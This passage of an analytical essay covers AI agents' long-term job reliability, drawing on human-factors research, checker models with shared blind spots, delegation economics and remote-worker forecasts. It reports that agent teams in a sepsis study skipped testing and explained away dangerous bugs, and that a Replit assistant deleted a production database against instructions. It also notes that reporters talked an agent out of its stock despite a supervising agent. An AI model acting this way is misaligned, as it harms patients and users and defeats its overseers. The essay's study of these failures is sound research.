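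To test whether horizons predict success in such a role, researchers would also have to compare several models, ideally with different horizons but similar release dates, since newer models are better at nearly everything. If models with longer horizons did the short tasks better but didn't find more unassigned work or keep more promises, horizons would predict performance only on the part of the job that a stranger could do, and employers would need a separate test for the rest.

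## How human organisations keep individuals competent over years

Employers have a similar difficulty with people, who often work better in a test than on an ordinary day. In 1988 the psychologists Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' everyday speed with their speed in short timed sessions, when the cashiers knew they were being measured. The two speeds were only weakly related, so a manager who hired the fastest cashiers in the timed sessions would have hired some who were fairly slow in everyday work.

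*Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) gives Sackett's conditions for maximum performance: people know they are being evaluated, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the test is short enough for them to stay focused. Typical performance is what they do over a longer period without that pressure.

Beus and Whitman (2012) combined the available studies in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance* and estimated a correlation of 0.42 between typical and maximum performance. If both follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for maximum performance has about a 64% chance of being in the top half for typical performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The exact correlation is uncertain. Sackett complained in 2007 that few studies had measured both kinds of performance in the same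 way and at the same time.

Motivation seems to explain much of the gap between people's sustained and peak performance. In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson had 138 students spend an hour and a half looking up hardware prices online, a task so tedious that several other volunteers gave up. The students tried harder during the part of the session designed to bring out maximum performance, and their results in that part depended more on ability and less on effort.

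An agent presumably doesn't slow down because it is bored, so the gap between its peak and sustained performance probably has other causes. Peak ability in agents also includes luck, which Sackett's maximum doesn't. Sackett said he could make seven of ten free throws when concentrating, and that a hot streak of ten in a row would not count as his maximum. Under pass@10, however, an agent gets credit for a problem it solves only once in ten attempts.

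### Attention and error rates

Attention also fades in people who badly want to do well. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they were on watch, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Mackworth had people watch a simulated display for rare signals. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter on military crews, the participants' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

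Urging people to pay attention did not stop them from getting worse at detecting signals over time. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their results reduced or removed the decline. Psychologists still disagree about whether people become worse at telling signals apart, become more reluctant to report them, or stop looking part of the time.

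People often supervise agents, and they miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, so a more reliable agent may make its human checker less reliable. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and as a result its supervisor catches 60% of errors instead of 90%. The share of tasks with an uncaught error falls from 0.2% to 0.08%, a 2.5-fold improvement, even though the agent improved tenfold. Mackworth's results suggest that planting a few known errors and telling supervisors which ones they missed would help more than reminding them to be careful.

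Engineers who assess dangerous plants estimate how often people make mistakes. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a guide for industry, starts from the principle that any task has some chance of failure even in the best achievable conditions. One of the methods it describes, HEART, assigns a standard error rate to each kind of task:

| Kind of task | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| Complex, needing a high level of understanding and skill | 16% |
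| Fairly routine, done quickly or with little attention | 9% |
| Routine, quick and highly practised | 2% |
| Returning a system to a set state by following a procedure, with some checking | 0.3% |
| Completely familiar, well designed and done several times an hour | 0.04% |

The analyst then adjusts for bad conditions. If a condition could at worst multiply errors by E, and the analyst rates how far it is present as P, between 0 and 1, the error rate is multiplied by (E − 1) × P + 1. For example, if constant interruptions could multiply errors by five and the analyst rates them at 0.5, a 2% error rate becomes 6%. These judgments are rough, so the method is better for comparing two ways of doing a job than for predicting the number of mistakes.

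Even the 2% rate is high for a job that lasts years. Someone who does 50 such tasks a day will make about one mistake a day, and has less than a 1% chance of getting through a five-day week without one. People keep jobs like this because most of their mistakes do little harm or someone catches them. A good part of a person's sustained competence therefore comes from the organisation around them, and an agent that runs a business alone lacks that help.

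### Handovers

Hospitals depend on handovers because no doctor can stay awake for a patient's whole illness. The doctor who takes over at night has more patients, most of them unfamiliar, and less supervision, as *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes. I-PASS, which Amy Starmer and colleagues developed, gives the conversation a fixed order:

1. How ill the patient is.
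2. A summary of the case so far.
3. A list of things to do.
4. What might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
5. The receiving doctor's own restatement of all this.

The fixed order makes it harder to leave something out. The restatement exposes misunderstandings while the first doctor is still there to correct them.

After nine training programmes for hospital doctors in the United States and Canada adopted I-PASS, which sets a fixed order for handing over patients, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* gives the starting rate as 24 errors per 100 admissions, so a 23% fall would mean five or six fewer. I-PASS also included training and an electronic tool, and the study compared periods before and after its introduction,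 so the fixed order may not account for all of the improvement.

Better handovers don't always lead to measurably better health. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 written handovers. Eighteen months after the I-PASS intervention, eight of the nine elements they checked were still better than before it, but readmissions had not changed significantly.

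Agents already write handoff notes, and the scaffolds that Anthropic and Cursor built resemble the first four steps of I-PASS. They mostly lack the fifth, in which the receiver restates the plan and asks questions, because the old agent has usually stopped before the new one starts. A developer could add this step by saving the old agent's history and reopening it for the new agent to question. This would take few resources and would catch misunderstandings, but it wouldn't help if the old agent was wrong about the state of the business.

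### Checklists

A checklist is for steps that people know how to do but sometimes skip. The best-known trial is the 2009 study of the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* reports that after hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths within 30 days of an operation fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Researchers debated whether the checklist itself or a change in hospital culture had caused the improvement.

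The Canadian province of Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to use surgical checklists. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), by David Urbach and colleagues, compared three months before and after the change at 101 hospitals. Complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%, and deaths didn't fall significantly either.

Chance is unlikely to explain this result. NEJM Journal Watch gives a death rate of 0.71% before the change and more than 100,000 operations in each period. If deaths had fallen by the same proportion as in the 2009 study, the rate would have dropped to about 0.38%. That drop is nearly nine times the standard error, so the Ontario study would almost certainly have detected it.

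A likelier explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted the near-perfect compliance Ontario's hospitals reported, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Peter Pronovost's earlier work on catheter infections, in which nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, fits this explanation. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* reports that infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. But the 2009 study might also have exaggerated the benefit, since it compared hospitals with their own earlier results.

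An agent can ignore a checklist too. In YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke its own written rule one turn after recording it. But software can enforce a checklist more strictly than a nurse can. A scaffold could block the agent from sending anyone to stock the vending machine until it had confirmed that the delivery was in storage. This would have prevented many of the first mistakes in the original Vending-Bench, but only if the designer had anticipated them.

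### Separate duties, routines and supervision

Many firms don't let the person who orders goods also approve the payment. Fraud then takes two people, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes. There are no trials of separating duties this way as large as the hospital studies, but the collapse of Barings Bank in 1995 shows what can happen without it. Nick Leeson ran both the trading and the settlement of trades in the bank's Singapore office, which let him hide losses of more than £800 million.

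Separation of duties works less well if the same trick fools both parties. At the Wall Street Journal, reporters talked Andon Labs' agent into giving away its stock even though a second agent was supervising it. A fixed spending limit in the payment software might have worked better, because persuasion wouldn't have changed it.

Organisations also have routines that outlast their staff, such as a monthly stock count or a restaurant's steps for closing its kitchen. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in 1982 that such routines hold much of what a firm knows. New employees can follow them without knowing why each step is there. But routines don't preserve everything. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple found in 1990 that wartime shipyards quickly lost a lot of what they had learned from building ships.

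Agents can follow written routines, and copying a routine to a thousand agents takes almost no effort, but they will all share any mistake in it. A firm with a thousand human employees usually has a few who ignore the manual. This is normally a nuisance, but occasionally they show everyone else a better way.

Training makes people steadier as well as more able. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a detection task over hundreds of trials until it became automatic, and their performance then held steady throughout the session. Supervision gives employees feedback and lets a firm start new ones on small decisions before trusting them with bigger ones.

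A firm could treat an agent the same way by raising its spending limit after each good month. But a probation period is useful only if the same worker carries on afterwards. If the firm upgrades to a new model, the old one's record may be a poor guide to how the new one will perform. An owner who had gradually come to trust Claude Opus 4.7 would have had no warning of Opus 4.8's setback.

### High reliability and normal accidents

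Researchers disagree about how far measures like these can make a dangerous system safe. From the 1980s, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied organisations that do hazardous work with very few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Much of a carrier's crew is young and leaves within a few years, yet planes keep landing safely. These researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and close attention to small failures. They also found that authority moved to whoever knew most about a problem, and that even a junior sailor could halt flight operations.

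In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex.

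Both theories are hard to test. Roberts and Weick looked at organisations with good records, some of which may have been lucky. Perrow can answer any long period of safety by saying the accident hasn't happened yet. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons and mostly sided with Perrow, because he found many more close calls than the official record suggested. A defender of high reliability theory could reply that none of these close calls led to an accidental nuclear explosion.

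Perrow's argument is less worrying for many agents. A shop, for example, is loosely coupled, since a wrong order usually costs some money and leaves plenty of time to fix it. Large teams of agents are closer to the systems Perrow described. Cursor loosened the coupling in its browser project when it stopped requiring every change to be error-free, so one fault could no longer hold up everyone.

Sagan also argued in 2004 that adding guards or backups can make a system less safe. The backups may fail for the same reason as the thing they back up, and each guard may do less because others are on duty.

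### When worker and checker share blind spots

Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its tasks, and a second agent checks the work and catches 90% of errors. Errors then remain in only 0.1% of tasks. But if half of the first agent's errors come from blind spots that the checker shares, the checker misses all of those (0.5% of tasks) and a tenth of the rest (0.05%). Errors then remain in 0.55% of tasks, so checking cuts the error rate by less than half instead of by 90%.

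More generally, let e be the worker's error rate, b the share of errors that are shared blind spots, and c the share of other errors that each checker catches. With m checkers that have the same blind spots but are otherwise independent,

final error rate = e × (b + (1 − b)(1 − c)^m)

For a 1% error rate and checkers that catch 90%:

| Checkers | No shared blind spots | 10% shared | 50% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
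| One | 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.55% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.109% | 0.505% |
| Three | 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.5005% |

When half the errors are shared, the second and third checkers are almost useless. In the earlier example of a year's work in 25 pieces, a checker that shares half the worker's errors also lowers the chance that every accepted piece is right from 54% to 4%.

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. THERP, a method for predicting human error, has five levels of dependence between two people's mistakes. At the "high" level, the second person's chance of failing is halfway between the usual rate and certainty, so a checker who usually misses 10% of errors would miss 55%, as in the example. The engineers who set these levels had little data, but they considered it safer to guess at the dependence than to ignore it.

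*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. If the models shared a blind spot on some of the questions they both got wrong and guessed on the rest, the blind spot would cover 40% of those questions, since 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6.

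That 40% isn't quite the b in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Some wrong answers are also tempting to anyone. And if the answer key is wrong, two good models may agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong, which could partly explain why more accurate models agreed more on their supposed errors.

Buying the checker from another company helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but accurate models from different developers also shared many. When one Google model and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection.

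The same difficulty appears when models judge other models' work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev, even with more effort. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who set the standard. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same mistakes, but no fixed rule it tested worked best for every pattern of shared errors.

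A test, a stock count or a bank statement is often a better check than review by another model, because it doesn't depend on what looks plausible to a model. Where no such check exists, a person may help, since people probably miss different errors than models do. The firm should measure any checker on the worker's own mistakes, because a checker that catches 90% of deliberately planted errors might catch only 45% of the real ones.

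### Teams of agents and safety

Sagan's other worry was that people do less when someone else might act. Agents can do the same. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), single agents and teams of agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Each team had one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model, and each coder wrote one part of the program.

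With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for two weaker models. Stronger models didn't always have larger gaps. On a second task, keeping misinformation out of a list of recommended news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

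Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its dangerous mistakes. When they did find one, they more often explained it away or left it to someone else. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the single agents' advantage over the teams shrank from 24 points to 4. On the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

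The researchers then tried changing how the teams worked. Having agents review one another's code didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Nor did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. The more successful changes had these average effects on the sepsis task:

| Arrangement | Share of cases caught, compared with an ordinary team |
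|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points higher |
| Safety document from the manager | 15 points higher |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 points higher |
| Safety lead and safety document | 32 points higher |
| Single agent | 24 points higher |

The figure for group chat could be due to chance. The safety lead's effect varied between models, and only the lead and document together worked reliably. The lead had responsibility for the whole program and could change any file, whereas a reviewer could only approve a part or send it back. The document instead seems to have made agents more cautious in writing their own parts, though it didn't make them test more.

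The instructions said that a missed case was fatal, and the same models made a safer choice when they worked alone. This suggests that the teams weren't simply choosing a different compromise, in which they treated fewer patients to reduce costs. A more serious concern is that another Claude model, which may share some of the agents' blind spots, labelled their behaviour from the transcripts after seeing each run's outcome. This doesn't affect the sepsis scores, which come from counting correctly treated patients.

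These projects were also short. In a business that runs for a year, a safety lead would itself have an open-ended role, watching for rare problems over thousands of routine decisions. It would need the sustained competence that the rest of the team lacked, so its owner might benefit from planting errors for it to find or having a person check its work occasionally.

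## How reliable an agent must be before it can take over a role

How reliable an agent must be depends on the role. An agent that picks the music for a café can be wrong quite often, but one that sets drug doses must almost never be wrong. Checking an agent's work costs money, and so do the mistakes that a checker misses.

### When delegation pays

Handing work to an agent pays when the labour saved is worth more than the cost of checking plus the expected loss from errors that slip through. For a single decision, that means

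s > c + e × m × L

Here s is the value of the labour saved, after paying for the agent, and c is the cost of checking. The agent's error rate is e, the share of errors that the check misses is m, and the average loss from a missed error is L. Rearranging gives the highest error rate a firm can accept:

e < (s − c) / (m × L)

An agent that makes 800 decisions a month will make, on average, eight errors at 99% accuracy and fewer than one at 99.9%. If each decision would take a person five minutes at $36 an hour, the agent saves $3 per decision, or $2,400 a month.

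Suppose the agent decides which department should get each incoming email. Anyone who gets the wrong email notices at once and forwards it, at a cost of about $5. Now suppose that the agent instead chooses customs codes for parcels. Nobody notices a wrong code until an audit a year later, when it costs the firm $2,000 on average. A person could check each code in a minute, for 60 cents, and would catch 90% of the errors. With these hypothetical amounts, the firm's monthly gain or loss is:

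| | Emails, no checking | Customs codes, no checking | Customs codes, all checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is 99% accurate | $2,360 gain | $13,600 loss | $320 gain |
| Agent is 99.9% accurate | $2,396 gain | $800 gain | $1,760 gain |
| Accuracy needed to break even | 40% | 99.85% | 98.8% |

The agent is worth having for emails even if it gets more than half of them wrong. A 99% accurate agent for customs codes would be very expensive without a checker and barely worth having with one.

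When errors are hidden, the firm may have to work out a customs code from scratch to check it. Checking then costs as much as the agent saves, so a firm that checks every code can't save money by delegating, however accurate the agent is. The firm may also not know the agent's error rate. It would notice a bad email sorter within days, but a 99% accurate customs agent could make 96 errors, costing $192,000, before the first audit.

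The rule sets too high a standard for agents because it assumes the person they replace makes no mistakes. If that person gets 0.5% of the codes wrong, an unchecked agent needs to be only 99.35% accurate to break even. But the rule can also understate the risk, because L is an average. If one missed error in a thousand costs $1 million, it adds only $1,000 to the average, but a small firm might not survive it. Such a firm needs a hard limit on what the agent can do, as well as a low error rate.

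### Kremer's O-ring model

The delegation rule treats each decision separately. In many jobs, however, one bad step spoils the good ones. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of this in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simplified version, the expected value of a product is

Y = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is its value if every task goes perfectly, and each q is the share of that value that survives one of the n tasks on average. For example, a restaurant with excellent food loses much of its value if the waiters are rude.

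Suppose a product takes ten tasks, and an agent with a q of 80% replaces a person with a q of 99% on one of them. If the other nine workers are also at 99%, the product's value falls from 90% of the maximum to 73%. If they are at 90%, it falls from 38% to 31%. An agent that saves wages worth 10% of the maximum value would therefore be worth using if the other workers are at 90%, but not if they are at 99%.

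Kremer used this reasoning to explain why skilled workers tend to work together. For mixed teams, it implies that the most careful firms should be the slowest to let an erratic agent do an important task. It also implies that as agents improve, the remaining people's care becomes more valuable, because a person's mistake spoils better work.

When agents' work is easy to check, a team can run ten attempts and keep one that passes. Several poor agents can then often replace one good one, which the O-ring model assumes is impossible. The model therefore applies best to work that no test can check, such as keeping a supplier's trust.

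Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, also model production as a series of steps that depend on one another. In their model, a firm may do best to give an agent several steps in a row, including some that a person does better. For example, an agent may be good at reading invoices and entering payments, but slightly worse than a clerk at the step between them. If the clerk does that step, the agent has to stop, hand over the work, and then take it back. If this interruption costs more than the agent's extra mistakes, the agent should do all three steps.

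Demirer and colleagues report that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones. This fits their model, but another possible explanation is that neighbouring steps are similar kinds of work.

Another theoretical paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), suggests that the best mix of people and machines depends on how their skills differ. In its model, separate all-human and all-machine firms work best if both are good at the same things but people coordinate better. Mixed firms work best if people and machines coordinate equally well and have complementary skills. Agents write code quickly but seem to be bad at judging what to sell, so a small online shop looks more like a case for a mixed firm.

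### Reliability as a set of measures

An error rate leaves out much of what an owner needs to know. Two agents that are both 99% accurate may differ in whether they fail at the same things each week, whether they can tell which decisions are doubtful, and how much damage their worst mistake does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to measure four properties separately from accuracy:

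| Property | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves much the same way each time it gets the same task | Run each task five times and compare the results, actions and costs |
| Robustness | The agent copes when conditions change | Reword the instructions, rename data fields and make tools fail |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence is a good guide to whether it succeeded | Ask it to rate its confidence after each task |
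| Safety | The agent's failures do limited harm | Have a language model look for broken rules and rate how serious they are |

They divide these properties into twelve measures. One is the consistency of results, which they calculate from p, the share of runs that succeed on a task:

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

The measure scores a task 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks scores 1, while an agent with a 90% chance of solving each task scores 0.64. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

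Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always gives its confidence as 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which work to check. If the customs agent discriminated well, a person could check the 80 codes it was least confident about each month instead of all 800.

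Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. They mention that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and a corrected set of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

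Some parts of reliability improved much more than others. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. They handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when someone reworded the request. Results remained inconsistent, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. On GAIA, some of the most recent models were worse than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

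The overall score probably exaggerates the problem for some employers. Two thirds of the consistency score measures whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time, which matters to an auditor but much less to a shopkeeper. The gap between accuracy and consistency of results must also close as accuracy approaches 100%. At 99% average accuracy, consistency of results must be at least 0.96.

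The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so reliability may have improved since. Every run also starts a task afresh, so the study provides little evidence about whether an agent stays reliable for months.

### Why 99% reliability is hard to measure

A short calculation gives nearly the same number as Thomas Kwa's estimate, in METR's January note, of 300 tasks for each range of lengths. An agent with a 99% success rate has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure. For a perfect record to be convincing at the usual 95% level, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

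n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

Higher standards need many more tasks, and so does allowing for a single failure:

| Success rate to demonstrate | Tasks needed with no failures | Tasks needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 30 | about 46 |
| 99% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because an agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time, comfortably above the standard, would get through 300 tasks without a failure only about 22% of the time. METR's whole January suite had only 228 tasks, of all lengths. Timing one expert on each of 300 eight-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, which is more than a working year.

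Running the same few tasks many times is cheaper but doesn't help much. If researchers run each task m times, and the results of runs on the same task have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 tasks, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.8, the 300 runs are worth only about 37. The tasks also have to be varied enough to include the unusual situations that would trip up an agent in real use.

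Another problem is that faulty tasks make agents look less reliable than they are. If 2% of the tasks in a benchmark are impossible, a perfect agent scores 98%, and every agent appears to have a 99% horizon of zero. Faults can be far more common. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Agents were much more accurate on the corrected set than on the full one, and their confidence predicted their success better. An agent that is confident of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

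Extending a curve from easier-to-measure success rates doesn't give a reliable 99% horizon, because curves that fit METR's data about equally well give very different values.

Some industries require more reliability than testing alone can demonstrate. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this through testing would take about three billion hours without such an error, or over 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aircraft makers rely instead on backups and on analysis of how each part could fail. That is harder to do for a language model, because nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong.

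An employer has an easier task than METR because it only needs to know how well an agent does one job. The customs firm could carefully check 300 of the agent's codes in less than two weeks. But a clean record would cover only the situations that came up in that time, so it would be weak evidence of how the agent would handle the Christmas rush, a change in the law, or a customer who sends forged documents.

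### When a 50% success rate is enough

An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work. Suppose a task takes a person H minutes, and asking an agent to do it and checking the result takes k minutes. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person does the task alone whenever it fails, the average time is k + (1 − p)H. This is less than H whenever

p > k / H

If a person needs two hours to do a task and ten minutes to check an agent's attempt, and redoes the task whenever the agent fails, the agent saves time on average if it succeeds more than about 8% of the time. At a 50% success rate, the person's average time falls from 120 minutes to 70. If the check takes 90 minutes, the same success rate raises the average from 120 minutes to 150.

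This is the best argument against demanding 99% reliability everywhere, and helps explain why coding assistants spread while they were still unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

The argument is weaker if better agents' failures take longer to find. Kwa warned that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. In the example, raising the success rate from 50% to 75% would save 30 minutes per task, but that saving would disappear if checking took 40 minutes instead of 10.

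### How much human oversight adds

Keeping a person involved is worthwhile only if the person corrects enough of the agent's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares people and an AI system on 952 questions:

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 68.9% |
| A combination based on the AI's confidence | 69.3% |
| A perfect choice between the two answers | 77.8% |

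People were right on 85 questions that the AI got wrong, but the combined system captured almost none of that potential gain. The AI's confidence averaged 65% on those questions and 77% on the questions that only it got right, a difference too small to show reliably when to trust the person. Some of the people's 85 successes may have been lucky guesses, which no system could pick out. But employees checking work in their own field would probably do better than 49.9%.

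About a third of those 85 questions came from tests of deception, though these tests made up less than a fifth of the total. People may therefore be especially useful for spotting deception, such as a supplier's lie about a delivery.

Human review can even make decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's advice as new evidence even when it partly repeats what they already know. In this model, once the AI is good enough, it does better alone than with such a person. A person who correctly allowed for the overlap would always help, so the model supports removing the person only if the error continues. Training reviewers to form their own view before seeing the agent's answer might reduce this error.

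Review also takes time, which limits how much a firm gains from faster agents. If a software change takes three hours to write and one to review, an agent that writes it instantly makes the engineer at most four times as productive, or only twice as productive if the agent's code takes two hours to review. *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (2026) models firms where human review capacity limits production and buying more AI makes each reviewer more valuable. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, described review as the next bottleneck in software.

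The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* reports that AI wrote 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% some months later, with human developers reviewing it. Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research, but that people remained involved and the research had not sped up significantly from end to end. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

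The 88% includes every change that an engineer steered, so it is not a failure rate. Steering could mean one sentence of advice or several hours of rewriting, and an engineer may step in out of habit or because company policy requires it. If ten minutes of steering replaces four hours of programming, the agent has saved 96% of the labour, but the change still counts among the 88%. That is an excellent result for an employer that wants help with programming, but one that wants to replace the programmer still has to find someone, or another agent, to do the steering.

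## Forecasts of AI remote workers and how they fared

Some forecasters expected that AI agents would soon need almost no steering. They predicted drop-in remote workers, AI systems that a company could place in existing computer-based jobs without redesigning the work. Others predicted only how difficult a task agents could complete. Agents could exceed every forecast about task difficulty and still be unable to hold a job, so the two kinds of forecast need to be scored separately.

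### Aschenbrenner and Altman

The best-known forecast of a drop-in remote worker came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he called it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2027. By then he expected chatbots to have become "something that looks more like drop-in remote worker replacements."

Aschenbrenner argued that computing power for training was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms added about as much again. The combined gain was roughly tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. The rest would come from "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who had arrived five minutes ago and hadn't read any of the company's documents. The model would be far more useful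 if it had those documents, the use of a computer and time to think.

Aschenbrenner's forecast has a year left to run. As he expected, chatbots have become agents, and models now think for much longer before answering. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective, found his dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. But people still choose nearly all the work that agents do, so his forecast will be right only if the AI remote worker arrives in 2027.

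Slow progress so far is only weak evidence against his forecast. He thought that companies might put off the tedious work of fitting half-finished agents into their business, then adopt drop-in workers quickly once they existed. If so, AI would take over very few jobs at first, then many within a short time.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an earlier date, 2025. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* quotes his January 2025 blog post, in which he wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" that year. The word he used was "may", which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, but one can still ask whether agents did these things in 2025.

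The forecast mostly came true in software, where AI was writing about half of Google's new code by that autumn. Agents were much weaker outside software. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT agent, a general-purpose agent that OpenAI released in July 2025, on paid freelance projects. It matched the professionals on 1.3% of them. A person with that record would not have kept a job for long, so the forecast was too early for most of the workforce.

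### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development told a few months at a time. In the scenario, the personal-assistant agents of mid-2025 are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. In early 2026, the best coding agent resembles a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management but is bad at even simple long jobs. By late 2026, AI has taken some jobs and junior programmers are having trouble finding work. A cheap AI remote worker goes on sale in July 2027.

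The forecasts' descriptions of agents have held up well. The scatterbrained employee they described resembles the agents that ran simulated businesses in 2026, although the best of those agents could keep going for a year.

The scenario's forecasts were too high at first. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. One reply pointed out that the faster of the scenario's growth curves reached four hours by the end of that year, nearly ten times as long. Another noted that scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, were about 75%, while the scenario's forecast for the end of that month was 85%.

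Agents later closed much of the gap with the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam calculated that the scenario's 80% horizon was 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's, which implies a forecast of roughly 17 to 22 hours for autumn 2026. METR's November results imply a best 80% horizon of about eight hours, so the forecast was two or three times too high. At the current rate of growth, agents are four or five months behind it.

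Naam's comparison with work inside the two companies is much less favourable to the scenario. But *AI 2027* used the kind of task METR uses, and a forecast is best scored on the measure it used. The remote worker in the scenario is not due for another seven months.

### Karpathy's decade of agents

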